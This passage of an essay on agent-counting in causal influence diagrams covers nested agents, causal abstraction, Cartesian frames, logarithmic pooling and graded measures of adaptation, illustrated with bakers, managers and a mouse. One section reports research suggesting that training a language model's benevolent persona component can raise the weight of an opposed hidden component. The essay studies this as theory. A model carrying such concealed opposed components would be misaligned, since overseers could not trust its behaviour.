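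One solution might be to draw the shared goal twice. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) assigns every utility node to exactly one agent, so a shared goal must appear as two nodes. This gives the right count if an experimenter can change one node without changing the other. For example, engineers might reward the robot whenever a sensor registers a smile. The experimenter can then change what the sensor registers without changing the woman's tastes, and only the robot's decision rule will respond. But in a true assistance game the robot's utility is the human's utility, so the two nodes could never differ, which violates the requirement that variables be logically independent. The procedure can therefore separate the woman from a robot that pursues an imperfect copy of her goal, but it merges them if the robot's goal is exactly hers.

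Two agents can share a utility node even when their interests conflict. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, a movie star and a robot each choose between two restaurants. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Suppose a modeller replaces their separate utilities with one node for whether they end up in the same restaurant. If the star's driver starts taking him to whichever restaurant he did not choose, the meeting depends on their choices in a different way. The star should now choose differently if the robot's rule stays fixed, and so should the robot if the star's rule stays fixed. Both rules respond to the same mechanism, and both responses would disappear if the choices had no effect on the meeting. The procedure therefore counts the robot and the star as one agent. A utility label doesn't show whether an agent wants more or less of something,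 so the grouping cannot distinguish allies from opponents.

### A repair based on recall

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition involving sufficient recall might separate agents that share a utility. An agent has perfect recall if it remembers all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when it made them. Formally, its decisions can be put in an order $D_1, \dots, D_m$ such that

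$$\mathrm{Pa}^{D_j} \cup \{D_j\} \subseteq \mathrm{Pa}^{D_k} \quad \text{whenever } j < k.$$

Sufficient recall is weaker, requiring only that the agent's decision rules do not depend on each other in a circle. Hammond and colleagues use it because it guarantees that a game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision. If it were used to count agents, a component whose decision rules form a circle could not be a single agent, and the modeller should split it.

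The test works in the drinks example. Which hand the woman should raise depends on how the robot interprets hands, and how the robot should interpret them depends on which hand she raises for tea, so their rules form a cycle. A single agent making both decisions would have to forget which drink it wanted between raising the hand and fetching the drink.

The method also works for the full assistance game if the moves alternate, both players see and remember every move, and only the human knows her preferences. Under the s-reachability criterion, the human's first decision rule forms a cycle with each of the robot's rules, and her second forms a cycle with the robot's second. The only way to divide the four decisions into two groups with no cycle inside either group is to put the human's decisions in one and the robot's in the other.

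This success depends on the robot not knowing the human's preferences. If it can also observe them, it no longer needs to infer them from her behaviour. In the drinks example, it brings the drink she wants whichever hand she raises, so her rule no longer matters to it and the circle disappears. The same happens in the full game, and the test then accepts the human and the robot as one agent, even though each could still be replaced or retrained separately.

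The test can also divide one person. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of matching pennies, a game in which each player chooses heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, and he loses if the two disagree. By then, he has forgotten what he submitted. If his rule was to submit heads, he should confirm heads, and if his rule is to confirm tails, he should have submitted tails. Because each rule depends on the other, the test would split him into an agent who submits and an agent who confirms, although the original counting rule correctly counted him as one.

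Changing the details of the test will not solve this problem. If Bob is replaced by two teammates who share his utility but cannot speak to each other, one of whom submits while the other confirms, every arrow and every terminal edge stays the same. Fox and colleagues list teams with imperfect communication among the situations that a model of imperfect recall has to cover. No rule that uses only the mechanised graph can count one agent for Bob and two for the team. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the fact that Bob has one body.

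Nor can the repair help Mr Jones. It divides components that are too large, whereas his lawn and his chess are already apart.

### Two managers and a shared result

A very small change in the system can also abruptly change the number of agents under the component rule. Suppose two managers run separate branches of a firm, and each chooses plan A or plan B. A manager's own result is 1 under plan A and 0 under plan B. A shared result $F$, which both choices affect directly, is $w$ if the plans match and 0 if they differ. Each manager wants to maximize the sum of her own result and $F$.

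If $w = 0$, the shared result is always 0 and neither manager has any reason to respond to it. The terminal edges join each manager's choice to her own result, and the procedure finds two agents.

Now let $w$ be 0.01. To test the first manager, the experimenter fixes the second manager's rule at plan A and changes $F$ to reward differing plans instead of matching ones. When the first manager's own result depends on her plan, plan A still gives her 1 and plan B only 0.01, so she does not react. But the procedure tries every setting of the other mechanisms, including one that makes her own result 1 whichever plan she picks. Plan A then gives her 1 and plan B gives her 1.01, so she switches to plan B. The table shows her totals after the change to $F$. Before the change, plan A was at least as good in every row, and we can assume that she picks plan A in a tie.

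| $w$ | Own result at stake: A, B | Response | Own result guaranteed: A, B | Response | Agents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | None | 1, 1 | None | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1, 0.01 | None | 1, 1.01 | Switches | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | None | 1, 1.5 | Switches | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Switches | 1, 3 | Switches | 1 |

She would stop responding if her choice affected neither result, so the edge from the mechanism of $F$ to her rule is terminal. The same argument applies to the second manager. The shared result now connects the two pairs, and the procedure counts one agent. It would still count one if $w$ were a millionth, because when a manager's own result is guaranteed, nothing outweighs even the smallest gain. For any $w$ below 1, the managers would behave under their normal incentives exactly as if $F$ did not exist.

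If the experimenter cannot guarantee anyone's own result, she sees no response until $w$ is above 1, so the count changes at 1 instead. If she can reduce the difference between the plans to 0.2 but no further, the count changes at 0.2. The change is abrupt in either case, and the available interventions only affect where it happens. A graded measure could let the connection between the managers grow with $w$, but here they are either in the same component or in different ones. For the same reason, a single edge that the experimenter detects by mistake can merge two agents.

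Sufficient recall makes the count depend, strangely, on whether the second manager sees the first one's plan before choosing. If neither sees the other's plan, then with their own results guaranteed, each one's best plan depends on the other's rule. This circular dependence makes the repaired procedure count two agents again, however large $w$ is. If the second manager does see the first one's plan, she can respond to it without knowing the rule behind it, so the dependence is no longer circular and the count returns to one.

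### What a component is

The rule groups decisions that are linked by shared ends, either directly or through a chain of other decisions. Suppose a hundred managers stand in a row, and each shares a result worth 0.01 with each of her neighbours. The first and the last have no end in common, and nothing the last one does affects the first one's results. But a chain of terminal edges connects them, so the rule counts all hundred as one agent.

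Such a group need not match a body, a mind or a legal person. The woman and her robot count as one agent despite having two bodies, and Mr Jones counts as two agents even though he has one body and one mind. Two companies that both value the profit of a joint venture would merge into one agent if the graph had a single node for that profit. A company whose two divisions never affect each other's results would split into separate agents. The graph therefore does not contain enough information to determine who is liable for a decision or who could be persuaded to change it.

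The grouping is more informative for predicting behaviour. If two decisions have terminal edges from the same utility, each decision rule will respond to that utility's mechanism under at least some settings of the other mechanisms, so anyone who plans to change that mechanism should check both rules. Neither rule has to respond under normal incentives, as the managers with $w = 0.01$ show. The grouping does not imply that the decision-makers communicate, want the same thing, or would choose the policy that is best for the group. The counting rule also puts each decision in exactly one component, so it cannot represent the two managers both as separate agents and as parts of a firm that is itself an agent.

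## Agents made of other agents

Two bakers, Ada and Ben, run a bakery. Each morning, each decides whether to bake a batch of bread. A batch sells for a price $r$ and costs its baker 2 in flour and effort, and each baker keeps the earnings from their own batch. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are 1 for baking and 0 for not baking, Ada earns $(r-2)q_A$ and Ben earns $(r-2)q_B$. At a price of 3 both bake, and at a price of 1 neither does. Terminal edges join each baker's decision to that baker's earnings, but nothing joins the two pairs, so the counting rule gives two agents.

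A flour supplier may care more about the bakery than about either baker. The bakery makes two batches when bread is expensive and none when it is cheap, much as a single profit-seeking agent would. The supplier might therefore want a graph with three agents: Ada, Ben, and a bakery that contains them both.

No game graph can have this form, because the counting rule of Kenton and colleagues puts each decision and utility in exactly one component. If the bakery's four nodes formed a component, a chain of terminal edges would connect Ada's nodes to Ben's, so Ada's two nodes couldn't form a separate component. For the same reason, components can't partly overlap, so the graph can't show two companies that share a director as overlapping agents. A graph drawn by hand has the same limit, because a causal game also assigns each decision to exactly one agent.

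Every agent also needs a decision of its own, so there can't be more agents than decisions. If a firm has ten employees and the only decisions are one per employee, there can be at most ten agents, so the firm can't be an agent in addition to all ten employees.

The supplier could try to give the bakery its own nodes, such as the total number of batches, $Q = q_A + q_B$. To test whether $Q$ affects anything, leave-one-out discovery would have to hold both bakers' choices fixed and vary $Q$. But if both bake, $Q$ is 2, and no experiment can make it 1. The total and its parts are not logically independent, so they do not belong in the same causal graph.

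### The case for a theory of nested agents

Jan Kulveit, who founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague, thinks this kind of limit is widespread. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, points to corporations made of departments, states made of citizens and bodies made of cells, and argues that AI safety research lacks good mathematics for them. He has three requirements for a theory:

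1. Wholes and parts should be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
2. The theory should be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense.
3. Its objects should represent intentions in some way, and not only actions.

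He also wants each level to be able to have its own beliefs, and goals about the other levels. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal. He admits that he has no satisfactory answer to the question of which collections count as agents. In practice he follows Dennett and asks whether it is useful to predict the collection's behaviour from goals and beliefs. A corporation would usually count as an agent by this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall would not.

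In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (AXRP, 2024), Kulveit explains what existing theories lack. Social choice theory, which studies voting and similar procedures, describes how the parts influence the whole but has no easy way to express the whole's influence on the parts. Market models describe influence in both directions, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do. However, the traders interact only by making bids, and Kulveit points out that even a few private deals outside the market would change the outcome. A pure market may also drive out its weaker traders, which would make it a poor model of a mind that should take all its motives into account.

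Kulveit also has a practical worry. Corporations and states treat people fairly well partly because they depend on people to do their thinking. If they move that thinking to AI systems, individuals may lose bargaining power while the organisation carries on as an agent. He compares this to countries that need their citizens less because they get their income from oil or diamonds. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and still democratic, Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions first, and that he expected only a correlation. The comparison makes the worry plausible, but the case for a formal theory rests more on his other point, that people can't clearly specify how a powerful organisation should treat its members until they can describe how the organisation and its members are related.

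### Whether minds have parts that are agents

Kulveit also applies the idea to a single mind. People suppress some of their motives, and some people seem to live under what he calls an "internal dictatorship". He tries to get his own desires to cooperate instead. He thinks the first human-level AI systems may be similarly composite, with one part tracking helpfulness and another harmlessness, for example.

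A commenter suggested that the key question was simply whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy had the right goals. Kulveit answered that "top" doesn't mean most powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society contains its members but is a much weaker agent than any of them. He added that a mathematical specification of how values should change would hold up better than one in ordinary words as a system became more intelligent, because heavy training may shift the system's understanding of a word like "honesty".

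The commenter then objected that treating a human mind as several agents models it very poorly. He said the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and is of little use. He expected AI systems to have separate components with different abilities, none of them much like an agent. Kulveit explained in his replies why a theory would be useful if minds were composite, but he did not give a reason to think they are.

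The online essay *Why Subagents?* offers some support for Kulveit. Suppose someone won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Nobody can exploit her by offering trades, but no utility function over toppings describes her, because it would have to rank pepperoni both strictly above and strictly below mushroom. Two subagents can describe her if one prefers pepperoni, the other prefers mushroom, and each can veto a trade. The rule "keep what you have" also describes her. The example therefore answers the objection that subagents are useless for describing preferences, but it leaves open whether her brain contains anything like them.

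By the causal test, if a mind has one part that seeks food and another that seeks safety, an experimenter should be able to change the consequences of one part's output and see that part's rule adapt while the other part's rule is held fixed. Engineers can do this with an actor and a critic, which they can retrain separately, but nobody knows how to do it with a person's desire for safety.

### A separate graph for each level

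The supplier can avoid the nesting problem by drawing two graphs, one for the bakers and one for the bakery, and stating how they correspond. The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which the correspondence is sound. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues gave a definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), and Beckers and Halpern tightened it in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019).

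The definition needs two maps. One, $\tau$, turns each outcome of the detailed model into an outcome of the broad one. The other, $\omega$, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the broad one. The broad model is sound if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau\left(P_L^{do(i)}\right) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities in the detailed (lower) and broad (higher) models. Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the broad model.

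For the bakery, $\tau$ adds up the batches and the earnings. The broad model has a total number of batches $Q$, which is 2 if the price $r$ is above 2 and 0 if it is below, and total earnings $(r-2)Q$. At a price of 3, each baker in the detailed model bakes one batch and earns 1, and the broad model gives two batches and earnings of 2. If somebody forces both bakers to bake at a price of 1, they lose 1 each, and the broad model correctly gives a loss of 2. Forcing only one baker to bake corresponds to setting $Q = 1$, and total earnings are $r - 2$ whichever baker it is.

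That last step works only if the bakers have equal costs. Suppose a batch costs Ada 1 and Ben 3. At a price of 4, a single batch earns 3 if Ada bakes it and 1 if Ben does, so "bake one batch" no longer has a definite effect. Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller allow only some interventions, such as those in which Ada bakes first. Beckers and Halpern wanted less freedom in pairing the interventions, so in their version $\tau$ determines $\omega$. The strictest form also requires every intervention on the broad model to have a counterpart in the detailed one.

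The maps must preserve the effects of interventions but not the labels, so the supplier runs the test for agency on each graph separately. With equal costs, the bakery's total responds to the mechanism of its earnings, but it would stop responding if the bakers earned the same whatever they baked. So $Q$ is a decision and total earnings are its utility. The broad graph therefore has one agent and the detailed graph has two, and each count is correct for that graph's variables.

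But nothing in this calculation requires Ada and Ben to work together. If they were rivals who had never met, the numbers would be the same, and their combined output would still pass the test. Economists use the same reasoning when they treat a whole industry of small firms as one profit-maximiser. With an abstraction, the supplier can therefore summarise the bakers as one agent, but she can't infer from it whether they belong to an organisation.

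Neither graph represents the bakery's wishes about its bakers, either. If a modeller adds Ada's loyalty to the broad graph as something the bakery wants, Ada appears there only as part of the surroundings. She is an agent in the detailed graph, but that graph doesn't include the bakery, so it can't represent what the bakery wants.

### Does agency survive coarse-graining?

Kenton suggested coarse-graining systems that have too many variables to test. He expected, though he had no proof, that this would preserve the presence of agency but might change the number of agents. He gave the actor-critic example of Kenton and colleagues as a case where the number changes, and the bakery is another.

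The first half of the expectation can't hold for every coarse-graining. A terminal edge joins two different mechanisms, so if a modeller merges the mouse's choice and its cheese into a single variable, no such edge remains and the agent disappears. Agents can also disappear when no decision is merged with its own utility. Suppose two ice-cream sellers compete for 100 customers on a beach, and each adapts their position to attract more of them. If a modeller keeps only the total number of customers served, her one variable is always 100. Her model satisfies the equation above for every intervention on the sellers' positions, but contains no agent.

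A weaker claim is more plausible, namely that some agency survives if the broad variables keep at least one agent's decision separate from something the decision affects and the agent values. Even this needs proof, because merging one agent's decision with another's may blur both responses. The claim also covers only the loss of agents, and merging can make an agent appear, as it did when the squares of the mouse's grid were merged into one position.

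### Subagents as shares of the available options

Another remedy is to define "subagent" directly, as Scott Garrabrant did in 2020 with Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are an agent's options and whose columns are the ways the environment could be. Each cell contains the resulting world. Formally, a frame is a set $A$ of options, a set $E$ of environments and a function from $A \times E$ to the set of possible worlds.

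The bakery's table has four rows, one for each combination of the bakers' choices, and a column for each price. Ada's table has two rows, for baking and not baking, and each column combines a price with a choice by Ben. The tables contain the same worlds and differ only in whether Ben is part of the agent or the environment, so Ada is a subagent of the bakery. In general, if the world depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$, an agent that controls $x$ is a subagent of one that controls $x$ and $y$. For Garrabrant, commitments also produce subagents. Ada after promising to bake every day is a subagent of Ada before the promise, because her table no longer has a row for not baking.

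Frames meet Kulveit's first requirement because they can nest and overlap freely, and wholes and parts are the same type of object. He calls them "a nice stab" in the right direction, but finds them better suited to actions than to beliefs, goals or intentions. This matters in the bakery example, where Ada and a stranger in another country also have a joint table, with a row for each combination of their choices. The definition doesn't distinguish that pair from Ada and Ben. A rock whose width could have been different has a table too. Frames describe what an agent could do, but an experimenter would still have to find out which tables describe something that adapts.

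### Subagents as competing forecasts

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) includes goals by representing an agent as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, where a higher probability means a stronger preference. This follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it seeks and acts to make the predictions true. Kulveit also considers active inference a promising start, because it expresses everything as roughly the same type of object, a belief. An agent's utility from an outcome is $\log P_i$, the quantity that training increases when a language model learns to predict text.

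Several agents combine by logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric mean:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ normalizes the probabilities so that they also add up to 1. An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. If every member benefits, the group is strictly unanimous.

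Suppose Ada and Ben have an empty room next to the bakery. Both would like a café there, but Ada's second choice is a bookshop and Ben's is a gym, and each strongly dislikes the other's second choice. The table shows both kinds of pool, with Ada and Ben weighted equally. By symmetry, the last column applies to both of them.

| | Café | Bookshop | Gym | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
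| Ada alone | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | −0.62 |
| Ben alone | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.299 | −0.62 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | −0.53 |
| Ordinary average | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −1.47 |

In the logarithmic pool, each person can nearly veto the outcome they dislike, so the café becomes more likely and both are better off. The ordinary average is like tossing a coin to decide whose preferences count, which leaves a 15% chance of the outcome each dislikes. Lee and colleagues prove that no group can benefit from such averaging without harming a member, but that logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone when there are at least three outcomes.

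With only two outcomes, even logarithmic pooling can't make both agents better off. If Ada gives the café 90% and Ben gives it 60%, the pool gives it about 79%, which is better for Ben but worse for Ada, who wanted it more. If they favour opposite outcomes, both are worse off. But the modeller chooses the number of outcomes. If she replaces the bookshop and the gym in the earlier example with "no café", Ada and Ben both give the café 70%, so they look identical and no longer have a reason to pool. Some agents are incompatible for reasons other than the number of outcomes. Lee and colleagues prove that there are groups of any size for which no positive weights make everyone better off.

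Pools can also be nested. A modeller can replace Ada with two subagents whose own pool is Ada, split her weight between them, and leave the overall result unchanged. But the subagents need not gain when Ada does. Suppose one half of her gives the bookshop 79% and the café 21%, the other gives them 5% and 95%, and both give the gym almost nothing. Pooled equally, these halves give exactly Ada's distribution. When she joins Ben, she gains, but the first half drops from −0.52 to −1.68 and the second from −0.19 to −0.30. Each half's distribution is more concentrated than Ada's, so each does better alone and has more to lose. Lee and colleagues prove that a part can lose while its parent gains, which is the kind of conflict between levels that Kulveit wants a theory to describe.

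One half has Ada's probabilities with the bookshop's tripled and the café's divided by three, the other has the reverse changes, and both are rescaled to sum to one. Any other distortion, paired with its opposite, would also work. Lee and colleagues prove that every agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents. Even the clockwork toy that always heads right can be split, because its final position has a probability distribution. Requiring strict unanimity excludes some divisions, including all divisions of the toy, whose position has only two possible values. When it allows any division, it allows more than one, because slightly distorting two members' probabilities in opposite ways preserves the pool and, if the change is small enough, everyone's gain.

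The main application is to language models that adopt characters. Lee and colleagues consider training that strengthens a benevolent component while the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was. They show that the weight of some opposed component must then rise, unless other benevolent components lose weight. This follows largely from holding the overall behaviour nearly fixed, since something must cancel the change. They present the result as a theoretical baseline and say that the components need not correspond to any identifiable part of a network.

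The theory has a more basic limitation for counting agents. A fixed distribution doesn't specify how behaviour would change if actions had different effects, so it can't distinguish the mouse from the toy while both are heading for the cheese.

### Selecting one level

In *A Macro Agent and Its Actions* (2020), Albantakis, Massari and colleagues instead use integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, $\Phi$, measures how much more a whole system constrains its own past and future states than its parts would if the connections between them were cut. A modeller can calculate $\Phi$ for different sets of elements, and for the same elements grouped into larger units. In a simulated agent controlled by a small neural network, Albantakis and colleagues found that $\Phi$ was highest when elements were grouped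 into larger units.

The theory adds an exclusion rule that, among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest $\Phi$ counts as an agent. For example, if Ada and Ben each scored 5 and the bakery scored 2 (these numbers are invented), Ada and Ben would be agents and the bakery would not. If they began to coordinate so closely that the bakery scored 6, the bakery would be the only agent, even though Ada and Ben would still have their own plans.

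Unlike the other remedies, this gives a definite count of agents without asking the modeller to choose a level. However, it does so by denying that a firm and its staff can both be agents, and Kulveit set out to describe cases where both are. It also picks out systems by how integrated they are, not by whether they pursue a goal. A tightly connected system may pursue no goal, while the two rival bakers, who have no connection, jointly respond to the price of bread as a profit-maximiser would.

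### Can a group want what its members do not?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that groups can have attitudes of their own. If a group's goals were always just its members' goals, the bakery might be only a convenient summary of Ada's and Ben's. List and Pettit's best-known argument concerns judgements. Suppose Ada and Ben take on a third partner, Cleo, and all three agree that the bakery should open a second shop only if there is enough demand and they can borrow cheaply.

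| | Enough demand? | Cheap loan? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every partner is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. In 2002, List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, always produce a complete and consistent group view, treat all members equally, and decide every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore give up at least one of the other requirements. For example, it could vote only on the conditions and accept what follows. The bakery would then open the shop, although two of its three partners think it shouldn't.

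The argument works if the partners are honest, but the optimal agents that Kenton and colleagues assume may not be. Ben believes there is enough demand, but he can say there isn't. The vote on demand then fails by two to one, and the shop stays closed, as he and Cleo prefer. The gap between the group and its majority therefore depends on members reporting what they believe even when this brings about a result they oppose.

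It is also a gap in judgement, and all three may want the same thing, such as profit. In the original bakery, the goals differ. The bakery's total earnings are the utility in the broad graph, but neither baker cares about the total. An experimenter could test whether the bakery pursues the total by making it conflict with a member's own interest. Suppose smoke from Ada's oven costs Ben 2 whenever she bakes, and the price is 3. If both bake, the total is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, and if only Ben bakes, it is 1. Two bakers who care only for themselves would both keep baking, so the bakery would miss its apparent goal. If they had a manager, or an agreement under which Ben paid Ada to stop, Ada would leave her oven off and the total would stay at 1. This experiment distinguishes an organisation from two people who happen to respond to the same price, which the abstraction alone could not do.

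### How many agents are in the bakery?

For the original bakery, without Cleo or the smoke, the approaches give these counts:

| Approach | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Connected components in the detailed graph | 2 |
| A separate graph for each level | 2 in one graph, 1 in the other |
| Cartesian frames | 3, or more if commitments count |
| Logarithmic pooling | No fixed number |
| Highest integrated information | 1 or 2, but never all 3 |

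Only Cartesian frames give the three agents that the supplier first wanted, because they count every group of people with options as an agent. For ten employees, that makes 1,023 agents. Separate graphs are more useful because each count comes with a test for adaptation and a list of interventions for which it holds. The supplier can use the broad graph to predict flour orders, while someone who wants to hire Ada away needs the detailed one. However, neither graph can represent statements about both levels at once, such as "the bakery is exploiting Ada".

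Pooling allows such statements, since a modeller can compare what the whole gains with what a part loses, but it omits the experiments that separate agents from other systems. A theory that met all of Kulveit's requirements would have to combine the two, with a test for adaptation that applies to overlapping sets of variables. If a modeller scored each set separately, the sets could at least overlap, because a high score for the bakery would not prevent Ada from having one too.

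## Grading agency by how far a policy adapts

Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not distinguish degrees of agency. If a single intervention shifts a decision rule from choosing right 70% of the time to 69%, and the shift passes both tests for a terminal edge, the procedure labels the variable a decision, just as it would a person's choice of career. The critic who proposed the three fixed policies raised this objection and suggested grading agency by adding up how strongly the independence conditions fail.

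A graded score should count only responses that disappear when the decision has no effects. A plain sum would count others too, because only one of the two tests is a test for dependence. The other checks that the decision rule stops responding once the experimenter has cut the decision off from its effects. The mouse that repeats a choice if it found the cheese and otherwise switches fails this check, because it still responds to the cheese on a floor where its choice has no effect. A plain sum would add that response to the mouse's score.

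Such responses can still be strong in different ways. The rule may change a lot, change under many interventions, or change in ways that lose little utility.

### How much the rule changes

When a policy chooses between two options, the obvious measure of how far it adapts is the change in how often it picks each one. When the cheese moves, this frequency changes by 40 percentage points for the mouse that repeats successes and by 100 for an optimal mouse. But averaging such changes can mislead when a policy depends on several things at once.

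Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, define the strength of an arrow by what happens when someone cuts it. One of their examples is a vaccine that older people request more often but benefit from less. To cut the arrow from vaccination to infection, one would give the vaccine to the same number of people at random, whatever they wanted. In general, cutting $X \to Y$ means feeding $Y$ an independent draw from $X$'s usual distribution. The strength is the relative entropy between the distributions before and after the cut, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If $Z$ stands for the other parents of $Y$, it is

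$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x',z)\,P(x')}.$$

The mouse example shows why the strength of the arrow can be a better measure than an average effect. Suppose the ice carries the mouse to its chosen side with probability 0.75 or 0.25, each equally often, and the cheese is independently mostly on the right or mostly on the left. An optimal mouse chooses opposite sides on the two kinds of ice, so it chooses right half the time wherever the cheese usually is, and the average effect of the cheese on its choice is zero. The strength of the arrow is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, because on either kind of ice the cheese's usual side determines the choice. Janzing and colleagues use an example with the same structure to reject the average causal effect.

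The measure has to be applied to the choices, not directly to the rules. If two cheese distributions are equally common and lead to different rules, the arrow between the mechanisms has a strength of one bit no matter how similar the rules are. Going right 69% of the time instead of 70% would then count as much as a complete reversal. When the measure is applied to single choices, that same shift scores less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, while the mouse that repeats successes scores 0.12 bits and the optimal mouse scores 1 bit.

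Adding up strengths is also unreliable. If a rule follows the majority of three identical reports, cutting any one report changes nothing, so each arrow has zero strength. Cutting all three does have an effect. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the strengths also don't divide an outcome among its causes. The 2013 definition assumes a graph without cycles or hidden common causes, but mechanisms often form cycles.

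It is harder to choose the probabilities that the formula needs for each value of $X$, because a mechanism that only an experimenter changes has no usual distribution. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a cause's actual influence, given how often its values occur, from its potential influence, under the distribution that maximizes it. If the cheese is mostly on the right in 99 environments out of 100, the optimal mouse's actual response is 0.08 bits and its potential response is 1 bit. They prefer actual influence, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate. For agency, potential influence seems more relevant, since the mouse and the clockwork toy behave differently only in circumstances that may never have occurred. But a system that reacts only to one bizarre intervention could also score a full bit, so the original objection applies again.

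### How many interventions change the rule

Coverage, the share of interventions that change the rule, handles that case more directly. The two managers who share a result $F$, worth $w$, are a small example. The experimenter fixes the second manager's choice at plan A and reverses $F$, so that it rewards differing plans instead of matching ones. She repeats this for each of the four ways the first manager's own result, 0 or 1, can depend on that manager's plan.

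| Own result: A, B | Totals before the reversal: A, B | Totals after it: A, B | Her plan changes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | $1+w$, 0 | 1, $w$ | $w > 1$ |
| 0, 1 | $w$, 1 | 0, $1+w$ | $w > 1$ |
| 1, 1 | $1+w$, 1 | 1, $1+w$ | $w > 0$ |
| 0, 0 | $w$, 0 | 0, $w$ | $w > 0$ |

Her rule changes in 0 of the 4 cases when $w = 0$, in 2 of 4 when $w$ is between 0 and 1, and in all 4 when $w$ is above 1. This coverage is more informative than the yes-or-no test, which cannot distinguish a shared result worth 0.01 from one worth 2. But it jumps from 0 to one half as soon as $w$ is positive, and is the same at $w = 0.000001$ as at $w = 0.99$.

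The jump comes from giving equal weight to four extreme cases. Let $d$ be the advantage of plan A over plan B in the manager's own result. She changes her plan whenever $d$ lies between $-w$ and $w$. If the experimenter spreads $d$ evenly from −1 to 1, coverage equals $w$ until it reaches 1, which is as smooth as anyone could want. Other weightings give other scores for the same manager:

| Cases the experimenter tries | $w = 0.01$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 2$ |
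|---|---|---|---|
| The four cases above, equally weighted | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Her normal incentives only ($d = 1$) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| $d$ spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| Own result of each plan drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 2% | 75% | 100% |

Which row is right depends on what the score is for, not on the managers. Someone forecasting next year's plans should give most weight to changes that might happen next year, but someone worried about unusual circumstances should not. A coverage score is therefore meaningless without a list of the interventions and their weights.

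High coverage is not always good, either. If the ice and the cheese both reverse, going right is still the mouse's best choice, so an optimal mouse responds to only two of the three possible changes (the ice, the cheese, or both). A mouse that switched in all three cases would have higher coverage but find less cheese.

### What it costs to adapt badly

Regret corrects for this. It is the expected utility that a policy $\pi$ loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ in the same environment:

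$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

On the original ice, the clockwork toy has no regret, because it happens to go the right way. The mouse that repeats successes finds the cheese in 58% of trials when it could find it in 70%, so its regret is 0.12. After the cheese moves, the mouse's regret is still 0.12, but the toy's rises to 0.40. Performance in the original environment alone would rank the toy above the mouse. The worst case across both environments reverses that order, but an average might not. If the original environment had 90% of the weight, the toy's average regret would be 0.04, still below the mouse's 0.12.

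Regret also gives the most natural grade to the link between the managers. A manager who ignored $F$ and looked only at her own result would lose at most $w$, and she would lose that much when her own result was guaranteed. If the shared result is worth a millionth, the link's grade is therefore also a millionth, without any special choice of weights. This grade depends on the units of utility, so comparisons between systems need a common scale, such as the difference between the best and worst available choices.

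### Low regret and causal knowledge

A system with low regret under many interventions must also have learned a lot about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this for a single decision that affects the utility directly but not the environment. They consider interventions that replace a variable's value by some function of it, such as a constant or the opposite value, and random mixtures of these. An agent is optimal if it picks the best policy for every one. For almost all such tasks, an experimenter who knows the utility function can recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility, just by watching how an optimal agent's policy changes across interventions.

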